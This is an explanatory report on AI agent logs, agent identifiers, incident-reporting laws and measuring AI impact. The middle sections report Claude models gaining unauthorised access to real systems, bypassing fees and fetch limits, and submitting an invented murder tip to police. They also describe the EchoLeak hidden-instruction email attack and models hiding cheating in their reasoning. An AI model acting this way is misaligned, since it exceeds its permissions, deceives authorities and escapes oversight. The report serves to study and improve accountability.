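| Session and step | Session 5c1e, step 7 of 9 |
| Agent | Broker's buying agent, version 3.2 |
| Acting for | Clinic account 0417, spending limit £2,000 |
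| Request received | 40 × nitrile gloves, medium, equivalents accepted |
| Catalogue result | Item 7730: box of 100, £5.00. Item 7731: carton of 10 boxes, £45.00 |
| Reasoning | 7731 has the lowest price per glove. Keep the customer's quantity. |
| Action | Place order: item 7731, quantity 40 |
| Result | Accepted, total £1,800.00 |

An investigator could infer from this that the agent noticed the pack size, since it must have used it to work out the price per glove, but failed to realize that a bigger pack called for a smaller quantity. Ezell and colleagues would call this an error of understanding rather than of observation. The two kinds of error need different remedies, because showing the agent the pack size more prominently would not help here.

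"Keep the customer's quantity" sounds like a standing instruction, so the next step is to check the system prompt. The £1,800 order was below the spending limit, so the limit didn't stop it. The broker can use the version number to search for other customers with the same problem. But the broker can't tell from the entry whether the clinic meant boxes or cartons, and would need the clinic's records to find out.

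The reasoning line should be read with some caution. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. The action and the result are firmer evidence, because the wholesaler has its own copy of the order.

System documentation covers the exact version of the model and the surrounding software, along with a list of recent changes. The list is important because even a developer can struggle to trace a fault. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes had caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial on its own. An investigator with access to the same version and settings can also rerun a step. In the glove case, the investigator could remove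 the instruction about quantities and see whether the agent orders four cartons.

The third category is what the tools could do and what state they were in, such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent used it. Activity logs often miss some of this. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent using a browser, where screenshots may not show that somebody agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

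Outsiders rarely get any of these records. In the EchoLeak case, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues couldn't judge whether the fix was adequate, because they couldn't tell from the public notices whether Copilot had misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or had correctly classified it as outside text and followed it anyway. Public incident databases have the same weakness, since they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions.

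### Identifying an agent and the person behind it

A log is useful to outsiders only if they can find out whose log to ask for. An agent identifier is a label that ties an agent's actions to a particular running copy and to whoever answers for it. The model's name is not enough, because thousands of copies of one model may be working at the same moment for different customers. A useful identifier would contain:

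- a number for the running copy, which matches the session number in the operator's activity log
- the agent's version and the company that operates it
- the person or organisation it acts for, possibly under a pseudonym that the operator can resolve
- what it may do, up to what limit, and when that permission expires
- a contact who can stop it
- a digital signature, so that nobody else can copy the label onto their own agent.

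Most websites today have much less information for identifying a visitor. A visiting program usually sends a line of text naming itself, but anyone can fake that text. The network address doesn't help much either, because an agent running on the manager's laptop has the same address as the manager.

The permission part depends on how a person delegates authority. The crudest way is to give the agent a password. The website then can't distinguish the agent from its owner, and the owner can shut the agent out only by changing the password. A common alternative is OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. The clinic's manager logs in to the broker's site and approves a list of permissions, such as viewing prices and placing orders up to £2,000. The site issues a temporary token limited to those permissions, and the agent presents it with each request. The manager can cancel the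 token at any time without changing the password.

This is more complicated when one agent passes a job to another. Token Exchange, a 2020 extension of OAuth, lets a token name both the person who gave the authority and the agent now using it, and list the agents that held it earlier. Ideally, each handover would also narrow the permission. A clinic that normally spends £200 on gloves might let the broker spend up to £2,000 across all its supplies, but the token for this purchase could have had a limit of £300, which would have blocked the order.

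With identifiers, a shop could let agents buy but require a person to confirm unusual orders. A site with a form meant for witnesses or patients could stop agents from using it, and a site that received nonsense from an agent could complain to its operator that day. However, fraudsters will leave the identifier off. A website could refuse all visitors without one, but this would also turn away people with good reasons for anonymity, such as witnesses to a murder. Identifiers are therefore best suited to agents whose operators mean well but make mistakes.

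Standards for identifying AI agents are incomplete. OAuth, Token Exchange and a standard way for software to sign its web requests already exist. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group in 2025 to adapt these signatures for bots, and NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. But these parts do not yet form a working system that a clinic, a broker and a police force would all recognise. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

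### Three agents and one wrong order

The glove order involved a third agent, which belonged to the wholesaler. All three followed their instructions:

| Agent | Instructions | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's | When stock runs low, reorder 40; accept equivalent products | Asked for 40 × nitrile gloves, medium |
| Broker's | Find the lowest price per glove; keep the customer's quantity | Ordered 40 of item 7731, the carton of ten boxes |
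| Wholesaler's | Fill any valid order from an approved broker the same day | Sent 40 cartons |

The clinic's stock system counts in boxes, so its agent left the word "boxes" out of the request. The broker's agent changed the unit but kept the number. The wholesaler's agent received a valid order from an approved customer and filled it. An auditor who checked any one log against that firm's instructions would probably pass it. The error becomes clear only when someone compares the clinic's request with the wholesaler's delivery note.

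One or more of the firms must pay for the 360 unwanted boxes, because the agents own nothing and are not legal persons. The wholesaler can say that it delivered what the broker ordered. The broker can say that the clinic's request was vague and allowed it to choose equivalents. The clinic can reply that a carton of ten boxes is not equivalent to one box, and that no human buyer would have thought it was.

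The clinic has the strongest case. The broker chose to combine a rule that can change the pack size with a rule that freezes the quantity, and it could easily have prevented the mistake by comparing the number of gloves requested with the number ordered. The clinic was also careless, because it left out the unit and set a limit ten times its usual bill. In practice, the contracts between the firms might decide who bears the loss, and many standard terms would put it on the customer regardless of the merits.

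Any of the three firms in this example could have caught the error, but each had reason to regard the checking as another firm's job. The case is therefore slightly less bleak than Reid and colleagues' warning that interactions between agents can cause failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach." How easily the firms could fix this gap in checking depends on the rules they share. On a common marketplace, an arrangement Reid and colleagues call federated governance, the operator could require every order to state its unit and decide in advance who is responsible for a conversion mistake. Agents that meet on the open web have no operator to set such rules.

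The firms would also need to join their logs. A shared reference number, created with the clinic's first request and copied into every later message, would make this fairly simple. Without one, someone has to match entries by time and product, which is impractical for a broker that places thousands of glove orders a day. Each firm also has a commercial reason to keep its log private, particularly once it suspects it was at fault.

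### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic reviewed its own agent records on a large scale in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

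Staff found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found the set in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. This result is reassuring, though the first search had also seemed thorough until staff found the missing set.

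The company next looked for milder behaviour. It examined runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allow access so that staff can grade Claude on real tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The server belonged to a university, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.
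- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It worked around access tokens or fees to reach data. In one case it queried a state agency's database without paying.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. The operator of one such service, da.gd, contacted Anthropic.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing their security flaws. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) links the disclosure to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) mentions the briefing but not the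 directive.

The false tip is the best-documented case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message Claude submitted, which begins "I may have information regarding this case." Claude then claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

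Claude was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it was not forbidden to submit forms. A false tip to a murder inquiry is arguably destructive, but Claude evidently did not treat it as such. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. The tip doesn't fit that description very well, because no restriction was blocking Claude. It seems closer to the glove order, in that an agent followed its instructions in a situation their writer hadn't thought of.

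Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. The gap was in fact 81 days, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny reports.

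Anthropic had already stored the transcripts used in its review, so better logging would not have shortened the delay much. A rule that flagged any form submitted to a police website could have found the tip the same day. An identifier on the submission would also have helped, since the website's staff could have seen that it came from a test at Anthropic.

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring catches such behaviour reliably. It says the new tools blocked every case in the report, but this was a fairly easy test because the company already knew about those cases. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. During the suspension, the company can't use these evaluations to see how Claude behaves on the live web. The suspension doesn't apply to customers' agents, which still fill in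 forms.

Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This is probably right for the Philadelphia tip, but in large part because the tip was labelled as spam. A more convincing tip might have led detectives to question someone, and in a statement published in Fortune, the police stressed that unsolved cases involve grieving families as well as investigators. Rijo criticizes the company for investigating itself and for not reporting the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the rate of false submissions is closer to ten in a thousand runs, which would be alarming, or ten in a hundred million, which might not be.

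The review was still under way in October, when Anthropic was scanning a larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its staff's use of Claude, and the environments in which it trains Claude with internet access. It promised to report new cases. In September, OpenAI had disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

### How much users leave to their agents

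A person who approves each step can catch a bad order before it goes out. Reid and colleagues reproduce METR's estimates, which show that the length of software tasks agents can finish with 80% success has grown rapidly since late 2024. The estimates don't measure how much people let agents do.

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of what AI agents do, drawn from Claude Code and from companies that use Claude through its API. In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds between a user's instruction and its next stop. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users.

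Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of those stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that as people gain experience, they stop approving every step but still watch and intervene when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to supervise a programmer's agent, because its mistakes can often be reversed. It would have helped less with the glove order, where a single unwatched step did all the damage.

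On the API, a person seemed to be involved in 73% of the agents' tool calls, and about 0.8% of actions, or 8,000 in every million, looked irreversible. Claude made these judgments from the text of each call, so it could easily have missed a person who approved the action in another program, or wrongly inferred that someone was involved. The figures also predate Anthropic's current models, and users may well delegate more to those.

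### What to keep, and for how long

Investigators depend more on an agent's log when people supervise the agent less closely. But an agent's log is more intrusive than a chat log. An agent that checks a clinic's calendar before ordering supplies may copy patients' names into its log, and one that sorts a manager's email records messages from people who have never used an AI agent.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an investigation needs more time. They suggest setting a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend money. Incident reports would contain only redacted extracts from the logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. A full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention, so they suggest strictly limiting who can have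 it.

Anthropic's searches show how hard it is to choose a default retention period. The company found the January hacking incident in August and told the police about the July tip after 81 days. If these had been ordinary customers' sessions that nobody had flagged, Anthropic could have deleted the logs under its usual 30-day limit before anyone looked. A longer limit would help in such cases but would also expose millions of innocent sessions to leaks and court orders for longer.

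Storage costs are a weaker objection to recording agents' sessions than they first appear. A session of 200 steps, each leaving a 500-kilobyte screenshot, takes up 100 megabytes. Storing it for a month costs a fifth of a cent, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month. Having a model read 50,000 words or word fragments from the same session costs 5 cents, at an assumed price of $1 per million, which is 25 times as much.

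As a compromise, a company could erase screenshots, web pages and reasoning after 30 days but keep an outline of times, identifiers and actions for a year. That outline would have been enough to find the Philadelphia tip, provided it included the address of the form. For the gloves, it would show that the broker's agent ordered 40 of item 7731, but not why, because the catalogue page and the reasoning would have been erased.

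## Legal duties to monitor systems and report incidents

Anthropic decided for itself which transcripts to search, whom to tell about the false police tip and when. Laws now govern some of these decisions for some AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires certain companies to monitor their products after sale and to report serious incidents. California and New York have narrower reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models.

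### Monitoring and reporting under the AI Act

The Act's main monitoring duties cover "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). Others serve sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education or migration control (Annex III). A product sold for ranking job applicants would normally be high-risk. The recruiter's ordinary chatbot is harder to classify because it was not sold for hiring.

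Article 72 requires the provider, the company that sells a system under its own name, to carry out post-market monitoring. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* reproduces the Act's definition of this as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. For example, the vendor of a CV-ranking product could check whether older applicants keep ending up near the bottom of the rankings. It could also ask employers whom they interviewed and hired, to connect the rankings to hiring decisions, which its own logs don't contain.

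According to one of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs), monitoring is needed partly because some systems continue to "learn" after sale. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, the same recital excludes from monitoring any sensitive operational data held by police and other law enforcement authorities. The vendor of a police system may therefore learn less about its failures than the vendor of a recruitment product.

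Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

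The European Commission's *Article 73*, which incorporates the 2026 amendments, gives three time limits. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (a breach of EU law affecting people in several countries), ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident. These are maximums, and the provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system probably caused the incident or, for a death, once it suspects that the system did. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

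The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, the provider must tell the authorities first. For example, if a system that controls a power grid cuts off a city, changing the software immediately could destroy evidence of what went wrong. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the European Commission.

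The time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, which leaves some doubt about when they start. If a hospital discovers a fault and tells the vendor 12 days later, the vendor may have 15 days left or only three. A time limit based on awareness also does little about poor monitoring, since a company that never looks for incidents may never become aware of them. For the false police tip, a 15-day limit would have started only when Anthropic found the tip.

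Reports normally go to the authority of the country where the incident happened. But companies that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models now usually report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, as do providers of high-risk systems built into very large online platforms. This should spare them from dealing with many national authorities, some of which don't exist yet. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only five countries that had notified the Commission of a contact point, and three more with provisional notifications.

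### Which EU duties apply now

The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Applies since 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 |
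| Monitoring high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Unclear: either since 2 August 2026, or from the dates in the next row |
| Classifying systems as high-risk, and most other duties for them (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems |
| Using a standard monitoring plan | Dropped; guidance with a voluntary template is due by 2 September 2027 |

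It is unclear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply because they are in Chapter IX of the Act, and the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only parts of Chapter III. Read literally, the amendment leaves both articles under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which is the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that the amendment even brought these duties forward for some Annex I products. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, puts the start of incident reporting in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules.

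The literal reading is awkward because a provider would have to report incidents with high-risk systems before the rules that define such systems apply. Its monitoring plan would also have to be part of technical documentation that it does not yet have to write. A deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident starts later too, because it is also in Chapter III.

Article 111(2) further weakens the literal reading. If a high-risk system is on the market before the Chapter III rules start, the Act applies to its provider only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. This seems to exempt systems on sale today from Articles 72 and 73, even after 2027, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Latvijas Banka's dates are therefore probably the better guide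 to what an authority could enforce, though a cautious provider might start reporting now.

The Commission could resolve this in its guidance on Article 73. It published a draft in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission had still not published the final version when the amendment took effect.

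The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment removed that requirement so that providers could design plans to suit their own organisations, but this will make their results harder to compare. For example, if one vendor of hiring software counts complaints from applicants and another counts how often recruiters override a ranking, a regulator cannot tell from these figures which product is worse.

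### General-purpose models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on general-purpose models, which have separate rules. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses this risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller models with equivalent capabilities or impact.

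act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty. The provider must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must do so "without undue delay", but Article 55 gives no number of days. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025 and made clear that sending a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

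Some new products may have extra time to comply. The Commission treats all versions a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. A version released in December 2026 might therefore have until August 2027 if the provider first put the model on the EU market before August 2025.

It is also unclear what counts as a serious incident under Article 55. The Act defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, but Article 55 applies to the provider of a *model*. If another company builds a badly designed companion app on the model and a user dies, the Act does not make clear how far the model's provider must go to find out about the death and report it.

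### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote from the statute:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
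- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

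SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a model that deceives them even if no one has been hurt, but they must report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. This is a strange choice, because the best time to warn other developers is before the thief has used the model.

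New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, which is considerably broader because a single injury can be enough if the developer loses control of a model. Sharing a definition also means developers don't have to classify the same events in two ways.

### Laws and public databases compared

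Public AI incident databases use their own definitions of an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident by actual harm, including injury, disrupted infrastructure, rights violations and property damage. Its monitor collects cases from news reports. The AI Incident Database also accepts near misses and cases that are only alleged. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance that incident monitoring under the AI Act is meant to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

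| Rule or database | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Mainly actual harm involving a high-risk system | Provider, to a national authority or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | Article 73 does not require anyone to publish reports |
| EU, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Model's provider, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | "Without undue delay" | The duty covers reports to authorities only |
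| California's SB 53 (New York uses the same definition) | Mostly actual harm; deceiving the developer can count without any | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm | Nobody has to; the monitor collects news reports | No deadline | The entries |
| AI Incident Database | Actual or near harm, including alleged harm | Anyone, to the editors | No deadline | The entries |

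The public therefore has little way of knowing how many legally required reports companies have filed, or whether they filed them on time. Enforcement by the AI Office should be easier to see. When it finds that a company under its supervision has broken the Act, or makes the company's promises binding, it must publish the decision and name the company.

### A false tip and a death

Claude's invented tip to the Philadelphia police harmed nobody and would probably have appeared only in the AI Incident Database. If an agent had sent the same tip to police in the EU, its provider would probably not have had to report it under the AI Act. The Act has no separate category for agents, and a general agent that fills in web forms is not obviously high-risk. Even if it were, the tip led to none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The reporting duty in Article 55 uses the same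 term. If detectives had arrested an innocent person because of the tip, the provider would have had to consider whether the arrest breached that person's fundamental rights.

The tip is not a critical safety incident in California or New York. Their laws cover deception only when a model deceives its developer and materially increases catastrophic risk, and Claude deceived the police. The OECD's definition also excludes the tip, unless it broke a law protecting people's rights. The AI Incident Database could accept it as a near miss because detectives might have acted on it, but the editors would have to decide how close the tip came to causing harm.

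Suppose a man dies by suicide after months of long conversations with a general chatbot, and his family finds messages that seem to encourage him. Article 73 probably doesn't apply, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. If a company had sold it as a medical device for treating depression, it might be high-risk, but Article 73 limits reports about such devices to breaches of fundamental rights, so the death would fall under the rules for medical devices. For other high-risk systems, the ten-day limit would apply.

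Article 55 is the most likely of these laws to require a report, if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk. The definition covers deaths to which a system "indirectly" leads, which is broad enough to include the suicide of someone whose condition a chatbot made worse. But it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before the provider has to report. Families, courts and researchers may argue for years about whether the conversations contributed, and a report delayed until they agree would be useless as a warning.

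The Californian and New York laws probably don't cover this death. One suicide is far below the scale of a catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the developer "lost control" of a model that encouraged suicide against its instructions, but that seems a strained reading of a phrase aimed at models that escape human direction. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it only shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. The OECD would count the death if the chatbot's use led to it, and the AI Incident Database could include it as soon as the family alleged this.

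A chatbot could contribute to dozens of deaths without its developer having to report any of them in California or New York, because each death is a separate event and none involves stolen weights or loss of control over the model. In the EU, whether the developer has to report them might depend on how much computing power it used to train the model.

### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Suppose a database lists 50 incidents involving chatbot A and 25 involving chatbot B. B looks safer, but the number of recorded incidents is the product of three other numbers:

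recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose chatbots A and B each have 100 million conversations with users. A causes harm in one conversation per million, or 100 in total, and half of these cases reach the news. B causes harm in five per million, or 500 in total, but only 5% reach the news, perhaps because its users live in countries that few reporters cover. An incident database compiled from news reports would then have 50 entries for A and 25 for B, even though B causes harm five times as often.

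Incident databases count incidents but not how often AI systems are used, and companies rarely publish usage figures that would allow anyone to calculate a rate. If recorded incidents double in a year when use quadruples, the rate of recorded incidents per use halves. The counts also depend on what gets reported. The OECD's monitor relies on reputable media, so a death in a wealthy English-speaking city is probably more likely to appear than a wrongly refused loan in a village. The AI Incident Database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, which is a sensible way to find more incidents, but a keen volunteer can raise the count even when the amount of harm hasn't changed.

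Repeat events are also hard to count. If a hiring product marks down older applicants at 300 employers, a database could list one faulty product, 300 employers or thousands of applicants. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the unsolved questions in defining incidents. A single entry can hide how many people a fault affected, while thousands of entries can make one software error look like many separate failures.

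Mandatory reports would reduce the dependence on news, but companies can report only what they notice. In the study of AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Even this result may overstate how well monitoring detects the harms that matter most here. Cloud customers usually notice when a service stops working, whereas a rejected applicant has no reason to suspect the ranking and may never complain. The study would also omit any incident that neither a monitor nor a person noticed.

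A count of reported incidents can still be useful. One well-documented case proves that a failure is possible, and several similar cases may point to a common cause. But it is a mistake to use the total to rank companies or judge whether AI is becoming safer.

### Near misses and the burden of reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines. The United States set one up in 1976. NASA runs it and does not reveal who filed a report. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

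Hospitals also collect reports of near misses, such as when a nurse notices the wrong drug before injecting it. Several such reports might show that two drugs have confusingly similar labels, which a hospital can fix before a patient dies. Busy staff leave many errors unreported, so the reports are much better for finding causes than for measuring how common errors are.

Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The case for one is arguably stronger than in aviation, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, while a pilot's misunderstanding may be peculiar to that pilot. If one agent sends a false tip to a police website, thousands of others might do the same given a similar form. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), recommends reporting systems for adverse events because even perfectly designed safety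 policies cannot prevent all serious harm. It adds that existing regulators could address some of the dangers these reports reveal without new AI-specific powers.

Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. The main objection is the amount of work. Sidhu and colleagues caution that wider duties could burden both companies and authorities, especially if people have to read each report. Anthropic's scan for internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take people about 767,000 hours to read at five minutes each. If a law treated every automated flag as a near miss, the important cases would be hard to find.

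The forms can also waste effort. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the Commission's template has fields for an incident's start and end dates but doesn't define either, so the "end" could be when the company fixed the software or when the harm stopped. The template's description of who was affected focuses mainly on users. This would fit a chatbot's customer but not a rejected job applicant, who never used the system.

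A narrower duty would avoid much of this burden. A company could file one short report for each *kind* of near miss, stating how often it happened and how much use the company had examined. For the false tip, Anthropic would report that an agent submitted invented information to a public authority, how many times this happened, and how many runs it had examined. The number of runs is the figure missing for calculating a rate. Bommasani and colleagues discuss thresholds based on computing costs or numbers of users. Either could exempt small firms, though the number of users seems a better indicator of how much harm a product could do.

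Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to send incident reports to the authority that can act against the product within a week. This is right when someone has died, but it gives companies a strong reason to decide that a borderline event was not an incident. Aviation reduced this problem by sending reports to NASA, which does not punish pilots. AI companies would probably report near misses more openly to a body that could warn their competitors but could not fine them. That body should not protect a company that conceals actual harm or reports the same near miss every month without fixing it.

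## Measuring effects on populations

Incident reports describe events that somebody noticed. They leave out benefits, and they leave out harms too small or too widely spread for any one person to report. To measure these, researchers have to estimate a system's impact, which is the difference between what happened to people and what would have happened without the system.

For one person, let Y₁ be the outcome with the system and Y₀ the outcome without it. The impact is Y₁ − Y₀, but only one of the two ever happens. Researchers therefore compare the averages of people who used the system and people who didn't, and this comparison mixes two things:

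users' average − non-users' average = average impact on users + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose analysts who use a chatbot write 12 reports a month and colleagues who don't use it write 9. If the users are more motivated and would have written 11 without it, the chatbot's impact is one report a month, not three. A usage study like Anthropic's could count their chats but would not measure this impact.

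A model's accuracy doesn't measure its impact either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Anyone who tries to measure impact is likely to meet several of these obstacles:

- No comparison group: if every school in a country adopts the same AI tutor in the same term, no school is left to compare them with.
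- Users who differ from non-users: programmers often try a new tool at the start of a busy project, when their output would have risen anyway.
- Unrecorded exposure: an office worker who uses a chatbot on a private phone looks like a non-user.
- Delayed or diffuse effects: a cancer that software misses today may kill someone in ten years.
- Changing models: a chatbot's developer may replace the model halfway through a year-long study.

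### A randomised trial of breast screening

Randomly assigning people to get an AI system or go without it creates two groups that should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the group without it can serve as a comparison. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

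In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software decided whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped them spot possible cancers. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising the work, both of which involved radiologists. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts behind the detection rates:

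| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later (interval cancers) | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show whether AI reduces them. It was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. That result is still useful because AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

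The difference in detection was statistically significant, but it is harder to tell whether it led to better health. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. The higher detection rate probably includes some dangerous cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years, and finding those early may save lives. It may also include cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Diagnosing these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they don't need.

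*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the optimistic reading because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. Sánchez notes that the trial's endpoints included neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis.

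It is also uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) points out that the trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. The trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might get different results.

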